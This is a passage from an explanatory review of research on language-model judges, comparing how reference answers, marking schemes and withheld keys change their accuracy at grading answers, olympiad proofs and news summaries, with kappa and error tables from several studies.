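The model's main prediction is that the reference matters most on questions the judge would have answered incorrectly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. It likens a judge without a reference to a student who grades an exam without the key, including questions the student couldn't answer.

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. For the other 160, experts wrote new questions on business and finance, along with full solutions. Three analysts, who could see the human-written solution, marked each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, and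 the majority of five attempts decided each judge's verdict.

They report agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the judge gave its verdicts at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge in the earlier example, which caught 30 of 40 errors and wrongly flagged 6 of 60 correct answers, has p_o = 0.84, p_e = 0.528 and a kappa of about 0.66.

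Because the judges had also answered the questions as candidates, Krumdick and colleagues could split the results by whether the judge had got the question right. These are the kappas when the judge graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Answered right, no reference | Answered right, human reference | Answered wrong, no reference | Answered wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
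| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The human reference raised agreement by 0.12 to 0.23 on questions the judge had answered correctly and by 0.33 to 0.51 on questions it had got wrong. Without a reference, four of the five judges had clearly lower agreement on the questions they had got wrong. The fifth, Yi, had poor agreement on both sets of questions.

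GPT-4o had trouble grading responses to the questions it had failed because it didn't know the answers. With the human reference solution in its prompt, it agreed with the analysts slightly better on those questions than on the ones it had answered correctly. This is evidence against two other explanations: that the failed questions are just harder to grade, and that kappa behaves oddly on them because most of the responses are wrong.

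The simple model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overstates its size. A judge that only solves the question and compares answers would flag every correct response to a question it can't solve, so its agreement on those questions would be zero or lower. All five judges stayed above zero, perhaps because they spotted some errors without solving the question. They may also have solved a few of these questions while judging, since the researchers recorded success or failure from a separate attempt.

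An overall score can hide how poorly a judge evaluates answers to questions it can't answer itself. If a benchmark has only a few such questions, they hardly move the average, even if the judge's verdicts on them are almost useless. But those questions matter most to someone who wants to supervise work beyond the judge's own ability.

The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was large without a reference and smaller with a human one. In the model, a high m would explain this, because a judge that repeats its own mistake has no reason to flag it.

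### How good the reference has to be

Unreliable reference answers in MT-Bench partly motivated *No Free Labels*. GPT-4 had written the references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 concluded that a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) has an area of 0 and therefore does not exist. The area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would have marked the correct answer wrong.

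To measure the effect of quality, they compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o answers correctly:

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by a human | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| A human reference altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so a reference's correctness seems to matter much more than whether a human wrote it. An unrelated reference did no harm. The altered references, which kept the style of the originals but changed the final answer, did far more harm than omitting the reference, because they led judges to flag correct responses. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it, which kept the verdict correct here, but Lee and colleagues show that judges also resist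 references that conflict with their beliefs.

A good reference can make up for a much weaker judge when judges grade single responses. In *No Free Labels*, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 on this task with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it had written itself. When the judges had to choose the better of two responses, Qwen scored 0.56 with human-written references, which beat GPT-4o with no reference (0.47) but not GPT-4o with its own (0.64). The paper's abstract states the claim without this qualification.

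An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), similarly reports that a single model could accurately judge answers to a question it had itself answered wrongly, once it had the reference answer.

### Knowing the answer and accepting a wrong one

Catching a wrong answer takes more than being able to solve the question. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found that judges often miss wrong answers to questions they can answer themselves. They tested eleven judges on 21 sets of tasks, using candidate answers from three weaker models, and had each judge answer the same questions.

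Their first result is weaker support for the simple model than it seems, because the gap in scores could appear without any skill in judging. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 90.84 on questions it had answered correctly and 35.31 on the rest, and the other ten judges showed the same pattern. This F1 treats "correct" as the class to detect, so it depends heavily on how many of the candidate's answers are correct, and the questions a judge can answer are mostly ones the candidate can answer too. A judge that calls everything correct would score about 89 where 80% of the answers are right and 33 where only 20% are.

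Lin and colleagues therefore split the items again by whether the candidate answer was correct. Most judges did well on correct candidates and much worse on flawed ones, whether or not they knew the answer. On MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when the candidate was wrong. A judge that solved each question and compared answers would have scored 100% on these items. If 60% is roughly the share of errors they caught, they deferred to the wrong candidate about four times in ten. All eleven judges overestimated the share of MMLU-Pro answers that were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

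Then they measured how strongly solving a question correctly correlates with judging a candidate answer to it correctly, using a partial correlation that controls for whether the candidate was right. A judge that solves the question and compares its answer with the candidate would show a strong correlation, since on correct candidates its verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right. Across eleven judges and three datasets, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5.

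I don't think this conflicts much in substance with *No Free Labels*, which reports a strong connection between answering and judging. As I read the two results, a model that gets a question wrong will have difficulty detecting errors in answers to it, but getting the question right isn't enough to detect them.

 A judge that has the right answer must still hold to it against a fluent wrong one.

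### When the judge writes its own reference

Lin and colleagues then changed the prompt slightly, giving the judge its own earlier answer as the reference and telling it to compare. This is still the withheld condition, because the judge gets no outside information and anyone could do the same with new work. The change in effect pushes the judge towards solving and comparing.

The correlations between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. Whether the verdicts improved depended on how good the judge's own answers were. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could correctly answer more than about half of the questions, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other benchmarks. Below the threshold, the judge was more likely to mark a correct candidate answer as wrong because it disagreed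 with the judge's own incorrect answer.

Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two responses to a question, with its own answer as a reference. On questions it had answered correctly, the reference raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.78. On questions it had got wrong, kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.14, though there were so few of these questions that the fall could be chance. With a human-written reference, kappa on those same questions was 0.80. Writing a reference first can make a judge use knowledge it already has, but can't fill gaps in that knowledge.

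### Judging by plausibility

A judge that can neither solve the problem nor check the steps still has to return a verdict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested judges under nearly these conditions. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, and a program had computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of some group of devices, or for the number of papers that meet a condition. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

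| Judge | Errors missed, with key | Correct answers flagged, with key | Errors missed, without key | Correct answers flagged, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 16.6% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Opus was almost perfect with the answer key, with a kappa of 0.982, but its kappa fell to 0.557 without the key. The two small models' kappas fell from 0.673 and 0.621 to about 0.1.

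In the simple model, a judge misses (1 − s)m of the errors and flags 1 − s of the correct answers, so the share of errors it misses can never exceed the share of correct answers it flags. Opus fits this, but the Qwen judges miss a larger share than they wrongly flag. They could still be solving the questions and comparing answers, since questions that are hard for both the judge and the model being judged can produce the same pattern. But one of the six systems was Qwen3-14B answering from memory, and it got only 4.2% of the questions right. A judge that compared answers with that success rate would flag nearly every correct answer, but Qwen3-14B flagged only 41.1% of them. It must mostly have been accepting answers that looked reasonable.

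Opus probably relied on plausibility as well, but judged it better. Solving the questions and comparing answers would explain its false alarms only if it knew roughly 69% of the answers, which is hard to believe for medians over hundreds of papers. On questions about comparisons and trends, its kappa was at most 0.09 without the key and at least 0.90 with it.

Judging answers by plausibility works as long as wrong answers look wrong. Opus accepted only 6% to 11% of the errors from the systems that searched text, but 46.6% of those from a system that queried the database. That system was the most accurate of the six, and its errors, such as computing a mean instead of a median, still produced sensible-looking numbers.

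In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found the same leniency in three languages. They first tested what the judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding it flipped up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human annotations on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how a typical judge would behave.

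A judge without the answer key isn't always too lenient. Opus passed some incorrect answers, but it also flagged nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers.

### Which claims each score supports

A high score with the reference supports the claim that a judge can grade answers when somebody has a correct key, as in benchmark grading and the reward systems for which Yan and colleagues built their test. They checked the use in reward systems by training a small model with different judges supplying the rewards. Judges that had scored well on their benchmark generally produced larger gains, and weak ones could leave the trained model worse than before. The score without the reference would mislead a developer who has a key, because it would make Qwen 2.5 7B look like a very poor grader when it is fairly decent with good references.

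To claim that a judge catches errors in new work, researchers need its score with the answer withheld, on problems about as hard as the new ones. A judge that solves 80% of the test problems may solve only half of the real ones. The source of the candidate answers also matters, since a judge tested on answers from an unrelated model may share more mistakes with a closely related one, and so miss more errors. Reporting how often the judge can answer the questions itself, as Krumdick, Lin and their colleagues did, makes it easier to see how well a score will generalize.

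A judge with some skill at detecting errors can still compare systems wrongly. Without the answer key, both Qwen judges in the solar-cell study ranked the system that answered from memory first, although it was the worst of the six. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's errors. Opus did better, but it estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the actual figure was 52.6%.

An accurate average also doesn't prove that the individual verdicts are right. When Han and colleagues gave Opus the passages that the systems had retrieved, but not the answer key, it estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and these errors cancelled out because wrong answers were four times as common. The average was therefore accurate by luck, and the verdicts would have been an unreliable guide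 to which answers to trust.

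## How much does a missing answer matter for proofs and long reasoning?

The baker's problem ends in a number that a judge can compare with a reference answer, but many tasks don't. Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) fixes two positive integers, k and d, and requires a proof that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The question already states what the contestant must prove, so there is no answer to look up. Other olympiad problems do have an answer, such as the pairs of integers with some property, but a contestant can guess the pairs from small cases without proving anything. The candidate that subtracted wrongly and then wrote 63 ÷ 3 = 19 likewise reached the right answer without valid reasoning.

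For proofs, hiding the correct answer means hiding a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. A reference solution shows one route to the result, and the candidate may have taken another. This weakens the solve-and-compare strategy, because proving the theorem one way doesn't show whether a different proof works. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) make this point about partial credit in *RefGrader*. Assessing how far an unfinished proof has got requires knowing how that particular approach could be completed, so solving the problem another way isn't enough.

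### The same proofs under four conditions

ProofBench, the dataset behind *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, allows the most detailed comparison. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Experts with olympiad or Putnam experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7, the usual competition scale.

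Each problem also has a marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the reference solutions. For one USAMO problem about polynomials, the scheme awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a pigeonhole argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving that this can't happen when all the roots are real and distinct. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. They used the schemes as a guide and gave credit to valid proofs that took a different route. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

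Six models then judged the proofs with both aids, with each alone, and with neither. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the judge's score and the experts'.

| Judge | Reference and scheme | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.069 | 1.330 | 1.680 |
| GPT-5 | 1.055 | 1.018 | 1.400 | 1.708 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.142 | 1.910 | 2.107 |
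| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.234 | 1.504 | 1.914 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.298 | 2.736 | 2.842 |
| GPT-4o | 2.197 | 1.827 | 2.371 | 3.001 |

Every judge did worst with neither aid. The share of o3's scores within one point of the experts' scores dropped from 76.5% to 49.5%. DeepSeek-R1's mean error more than doubled, to 2.842 points, which is large enough that a proof with some partial progress could be graded as nearly complete.

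Removing both aids also makes the judges score more generously. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the experts' score, so a positive bias means that the judge is too generous. o3's bias rose from −0.008 with both aids to +0.924 with neither, GPT-5's from +0.295 to +1.034, and DeepSeek-R1's from +0.732 to +2.581. Since R1's bias without the aids is almost as large as its mean error, nearly all its mistakes must have been scores that were too high.

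The mean error depends on both whether a judge detects a flaw and how many points it deducts for it, so these figures aren't rates of missed errors. A judge that gives 3 points to a proof that deserves 0 is off by 3, even if it has detected that the proof fails. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have moved their scores slightly closer to the models' scores.

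### Why the marking scheme helps more than the solution

For all six judges, the marking scheme alone reduced the error more than the reference solution alone. With o3, the scheme reduced the error by 0.61 points and the solution by 0.35. With DeepSeek-R1, the scheme reduced it by 1.54 points and the solution by only 0.11, so R1 graded almost as badly with a full correct proof as with neither aid. Five of the six judges did best with the scheme alone, while o3 did slightly better with both.

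A grading scheme identifies the steps that matter, which a judge would otherwise have to extract from the solution. It also shows how the graders divide the 7 points. A judge could not work out from mathematics alone that the pigeonhole argument is worth 2 points rather than 3. The judges in this experiment had the same scheme as the experts, so some of the improvement comes from knowing the graders' conventions and has little to do with finding errors.

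The ProofBench researchers measured this by swapping the grading scheme. With the reference solution and the original scheme, o3's mean error was 0.964. It rose to 1.156 with a new scheme from the same model and prompt, and to 1.196 with a scheme written by o3. With the reference solution and no scheme, it was 1.330. The replacement schemes kept between a third and a half of the benefit of adding the original scheme to the reference solution. The rest seems to depend on having the scheme the graders used.

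In *RefGrader*, the judge never sees the graders' scheme and has to write one. Mahdavi and colleagues collected reference solutions from an online forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through five steps:

1. Group the reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the candidate proof.
3. Break that reference into its main ideas and their smaller steps.
4. Distribute 7 points among the main ideas.
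5. Look for errors in the candidate, both directly and as contradictions with the reference, and assign a grade.

The researchers tested the workflow on two sets of proofs that people had graded. One had 90 problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the olympiad's problems come, with solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other started from 385 solutions to IMO and USAMO problems on MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions. Most had scored zero, so the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros. They compared the full workflow with a single prompt that had no reference, and with a shorter version that supplied a matching reference but no scheme.

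| What the judge had | Mean error, MathArena | Mean error, IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matching reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and a scheme it wrote itself | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Reference and the best variant of such a scheme | 1.26 | 1.19 |

The best variant on MathArena awarded points for intermediate results, regardless of how the candidate reached them. On the Shortlist, the best variant gave more points to steps that were harder to think of. Combining the two worked less well than either alone. Averaging several runs of the same method mostly brought no consistent gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

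The self-written schemes contained no information about how the human graders had divided the points, yet they helped far more than the reference solution alone. The benefit in ProofBench is therefore unlikely to have come entirely from grading conventions. A correct proof seems to help a judge mainly after someone, or the judge itself, has turned it into a list of what counts as progress. But that list has to come from a correct proof, so the workflow can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved.

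### Too many points for weak proofs

In ProofBench, o3 mainly scored bad proofs too high when it judged without the reference and scheme. In over 60% of cases, it gave a higher score with neither aid than with both. Without them, it gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it scored 0.8 points higher with the aids than without them. Removing the reference and scheme therefore moved scores towards the middle.

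Mahdavi and colleagues saw much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost never gave less than 3 points when it had no reference. On MathArena its mean error was 2.32, larger than the 1.87 that would result from giving every proof the average mark. Even so, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.66, and it was good at distinguishing complete proofs, worth 6 or 7, from all the others. On these two datasets, the missing reference harmed the grading of partial credit much more than the judgment of whether a proof is correct.

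The gap is wider for proofs by weaker models. For ProofBench, two small models attempted 36 of the problems, and about 70% of their proofs earned no points. Without the reference and scheme, o3's mean error in grading these proofs rose from 0.486 to 1.764 points, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.750 to 3.653, more than half the scale.

Some of the over-scoring is large enough to change the verdict. On a 2022 Putnam problem, o3 with the aids detected that a key inequality in a proof fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Without them, it described the same proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. The researchers read the 20 proofs whose two scores differed most, all by at least 4 points, and found that 80% were polished but had fundamental logical errors. Because these were the most extreme cases, that figure may not be typical of o3's mistakes.

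A judge that has a reference can still be misled by a polished presentation. The researchers' best system, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five runs of o3 with both the reference and the scheme, and has a mean error of 0.926. The researchers also read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' score by 2 points or more. ProofGrader sometimes rewarded a proof whose layout followed the scheme even though its central claim was false, or treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. It gave too little credit about as often as too much, for example by penalising proofs that began with a false start, even when a complete and correct argument followed.

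The researchers also connect over-scoring to whether the judge can solve the problem. On problems where o3's own proof earned 2 points or less, o3 without the aids over-scored by 1.4 points on average. On problems where its proof earned at least 5, the version with the aids gave scores 0.9 points higher. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do worst on questions they can't answer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because proofs of problems that o3 can't solve tend to be bad, and one of the three for each problem is o3's own failed attempt. Splitting the problems by o3's ability therefore largely splits the proofs by quality, and the over-scoring of weak proofs could produce the same pattern by itself.

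The over-scoring matters when people use a judge to choose between proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and different judges then tried to pick the best one. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 from always choosing the best proof. An o3 judge with neither aid made much poorer choices than one with the marking scheme.

### A test in which hiding the reference made judges stricter

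In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a different kind of flawed proof. Their dataset, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025. The researchers started from a correct solution, chose a target grade at random, and inserted errors that would lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps, misapplied theorems and conceptual mistakes. Two experts then graded all 48 solutions independently and settled their disagreements.

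In the Full setting, the judge gets the problem, the candidate, the reference solution and the marking scheme. In the Blind setting, it gets only the problem and the candidate. The study covers 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and 14 of them judged the 48 solutions in both settings. These are the averages for the 14:

| Measure | Full | Blind |
|---|---|---|
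| Weighted kappa | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with human grades | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Bias | +1.48 | −0.51 |

Weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a 1-point disagreement. The two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 in the Full setting, and the best model in the Blind setting reached 0.53.

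Without the reference and scheme, the judges became worse at telling better solutions from worse ones, but their scores were no further from the human grades on average. They also became stricter, which is the reverse of what happened in ProofBench. (One appendix of the study describes the change in bias the other way round, but the study's own definition and its tables of results give the signs shown here.)

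The unchanged mean error conceals large changes in both directions. The next table uses each judge's most common grade over 16 attempts.

| Judge | Kappa, Full | Kappa, Blind | Mean error, Full | Mean error, Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.27 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 2.23 | 1.65 |
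| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 2.40 |

The first three judges needed the reference and scheme, while the last three did better without them. The figures for any single model are rough because the test used only 48 solutions to six problems, but the gaps are wide.

Ospanov and colleagues blame the way weaker judges use a marking scheme. These judges go through it line by line and award points whenever the candidate mentions the right theorem or construction, even if an earlier mistake has made that step meaningless. In the most extreme case, the human grade was 0, but Kimi K2.5 gave the solution full marks in all 16 attempts when it had the scheme, and called the candidate's faulty graph "a viable reformulation". Without the scheme, it listed six major issues, starting with that graph, and gave an average of 0.69 points. GPT-5 Mini made a subtler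 mistake on the same problem. It gave no points for the graph but gave partial credit for later steps, even though it noted that they relied on the graph.

The effects on ProofBench and Trojan-Bench could differ in direction because of the judges, the prompts or the proofs. A side experiment by Ospanov and colleagues suggests the proofs are the reason, because it tested the same two Qwen models on both datasets and still found opposite effects. On ProofBench, removing the reference and scheme raised the bias of Qwen3.5-9B from +1.11 to +1.98 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from +0.41 to +1.04. On Trojan-Bench, it lowered the 9B model's bias from +3.23 to +0.63 and the 27B model's from +1.54 to −3.40.

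A likely reason is that the flawed solutions in Trojan-Bench are edited copies of correct ones. When the correct solution is also in the prompt, a weak judge finds matching text almost everywhere and gives credit for it. Proofs that a model writes from scratch rarely follow the reference so closely, so the reference is more likely to help the judge notice what they lack. If this is right, a judge's score with the reference depends partly on how the flawed solutions were made, and ProofBench is the better guide to how judges grade proofs that models write without a reference.

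Improvements in the Full setting also failed to carry over to the Blind one. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic flawed solutions, some with the reference and scheme and some without, then tested it on USAMO 2025 problems excluded from the training data. Its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.23 in the Full setting but only from 0.06 to 0.08 in the Blind setting. They also devised a method in which the model writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7 and then rates those defences. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but it can't run in the Blind setting because it checks each defence against the reference. The researchers acknowledge that peer reviewers of new theorems have no such reference. A developer who tuned a judge only in the Full setting could therefore improve its grading there without making it much better at judging new mathematics.

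### The right verdict for the wrong reason

So far, a judge's score has counted as good if it was close to the experts', whatever reason the judge gave. Suppose a judge rejects the baker's solution because it miscalculates 6 × 14 as 86. The correct verdict counts as a hit, but a person who acts on the explanation will change a correct line and leave the faulty subtraction. If a judge flags 80 of 100 flawed solutions and names the real error in 60 of those 80, its recall is 0.80, but it has located the error in only 60% of the solutions. Longer reasoning has more steps that a judge could wrongly blame.

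Recchia and colleagues argue that research on oversight has paid too little attention to this difference. Most experiments check whether a judge reaches the right yes-or-no verdict. A judge that relies on a rule of thumb, such as distrusting solutions that look hurried, may become less accurate when the problems get harder or the solutions more polished. Debate experiments, in which two models argue before a judge, have the same weakness. The debater defending the truth might win with a false but persuasive objection, and a record of who won wouldn't show this.

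Their FindTheFlaws collection also makes it possible to check the reason for a verdict. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language built on formal logic. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the specific error. The researchers concentrated on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so a judge could reach many correct verdicts by solving the problem and comparing conclusions, without finding any faulty step.

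On GPQA Diamond Plus, the collection's set of very hard science questions, the best unaided model identified the expert's error in 69.1% of cases. When the researchers gave o3 a correct solution and a flawed one, each labelled, it reached 78.5%. The 9.4-point difference is a poor estimate of how much a reference solution helps. The confidence intervals overlap, so some or all of it could be chance, and the labels also told o3 that a flaw existed.

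Even when o3 had a correct solution and knew the other one was flawed, it named the error the expert had identified in only 78.5% of cases. Some of the misses may be disagreements over which mistake to name, since human annotators also often disagree about the first wrong step. But a reference solution clearly doesn't reduce finding a faulty step to a simple comparison, the way a reference answer can for checking a sum.

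## Can showing a correct answer make the judge worse?

Showing a correct answer can make the judge worse. In the Trojan-Bench comparison, some judges graded olympiad proofs better without the reference solution and marking scheme, and the same can happen with much simpler material. A judge may reject the reference and rely on its prior knowledge, which mostly leaves it about as accurate as it would be without a reference. Or it may treat the reference as the only good answer and flag anything that differs from it, which can make it less accurate.

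### One good summary among many

Suppose a news article reports that an old oven started a fire in a bakery, that the shop closed for three days and that nobody was hurt. One summary mentions the oven and the closure, and another mentions the closure and the lack of injuries. Both are faithful to the article, but a judge that checks the second summary against the first may wrongly flag the lack of injuries as invented, because the first summary doesn't mention it.

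Kumar and colleagues measured how a reference summary affects the judge, using FRANK, a set of news summaries in which people labeled each sentence as factually correct or not. FRANK also has a human-written reference summary for every article. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read 310 summaries under four conditions. The summaries contained 632 sentences, 320 of which had errors.

| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
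|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

A judge of summaries would normally have the source article. Adding a correct reference summary removed about three quarters of the improvement in balanced accuracy that the article had provided. The judge found more errors with both texts than with the article alone, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences.

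Showing the judge only the reference summary was no better than showing it no reference material. It is unclear whether it made the judge worse, because false alarms rose from 80% to 85% but the rise was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods. In two repeat runs, balanced accuracy barely changed for either condition that included the reference.

Kumar and colleagues found that the judge's false-positive rate with both texts differed by 15 points from its rate with the reference alone, and by 39 points from its rate with the article alone. They believe that the judge flags faithful sentences that the reference omits, as in the bakery example. They also suggest that it relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. They didn't test either claim directly. One way to test the first would be to check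 whether the false alarms fall mostly on sentences that the reference omits.

The order of the conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages. The researchers ran the judge three times and counted a sentence as flagged if any run flagged it, which raises false alarms in every condition. The judge wrote its complaints in free text, so a small language model matched each complaint to a sentence, and no person checked the matches. The results also come from only one judge and one set of summaries.

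### When only one answer is right

The same researchers got the opposite result on HaluEval's question-answering set, which pairs a correct answer to each question with a false one. The judge saw the question in every condition in this table:

| Shown with the question and answer | False answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
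| Supporting passage | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

Here the reference helped even more than the source passage, and adding it to the passage also helped, by 0.051. These runs were exploratory, made after the researchers had finished testing their written predictions, but two repeats gave almost the same results.

Part of the gain arises because the judge can pass a correct answer just by noticing that it repeats the reference. About nine tenths of the rise from 0.645 to 0.919 comes from fewer false alarms, which this shortcut reduces. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider the share of false answers caught a fairer comparison, and on that measure the reference is only about three points better than the passage. Even with the correct answer in its prompt, the judge missed 12% of the false answers, so it wasn't simply comparing the two.

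Another result from HaluEval suggests that a judge can mislead itself in much the same way. Kumar and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't see the passage to do worse if they also removed the question, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. It flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer.

They think that seeing the question led the judge to form its own idea of the answer and use that as a reference. This would fit Lin and colleagues' finding that judges tended to reject correct candidates when using their own wrong answers as references. But the HaluEval prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered. It is also odd that a judge could reach 0.790 without seeing the question. The false answers in this dataset may be recognisable by their style or by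 general knowledge. If so, the result might not carry over to other questions.

### Between one answer and many

Most tasks fall somewhere between a factual question and a news summary. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the difficulty the "one-to-many" problem, because one input has many valid outputs and a fixed reference penalises those that don't resemble it. They had GPT-4 score outputs on four kinds of task, with and without a human-written reference. The table gives the Kendall correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means both ranked the outputs in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

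| Task | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 |
| Summarisation | 31.8 | 32.6 |
| Turning data into text | 38.0 | 37.4 |
| Story writing | 23.8 | 17.6 |

The reference helped most with translation, where the source text determines most of the content, and did the most harm with stories. The score of a small Llama model that the researchers had trained as a judge fell even further on stories, from 25.7 to 8.8. These are quality ratings from an old model, so they are weak evidence about current error detection, but the pattern is what we would expect from the one-to-many problem.

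To address this, Zhang and colleagues had a model revise the candidate and used the revised version as the reference. This reference stays close to the candidate, so the judge is less likely to penalise a legitimate choice of content. On stories, this brought GPT-4's score back to 25.1, slightly above its score with no reference.

A reference can help on open-ended tasks, though. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) tested 11 judges on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two outputs. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time using the paper's own prompt without a reference, and 79.1% with a reference from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. On summaries written to follow particular instructions, agreement rose from 71.0% to 74.5%. With two older prompts that supplied the reference but little guidance, agreement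 was only 74.0% and 74.8% overall.

So the FRANK result doesn't justify a general ban on references for open-ended work, though Kumar and colleagues recommend something close to one. The effect of a reference probably depends on the type of verdict. A judge that must flag errors one by one can mistake any legitimate departure from the reference for an error, whereas a judge choosing between two summaries only has to decide which is better, even though both may depart from the reference.

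Shi and colleagues even instruct the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That could help it choose between a concise answer and a padded one, but would probably have made the problem worse on FRANK. The type of verdict can't be the whole explanation, since they also report gains when judges scored one output at a time. Still, giving an output a lower score is a much weaker claim than saying that a particular sentence is false.

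### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

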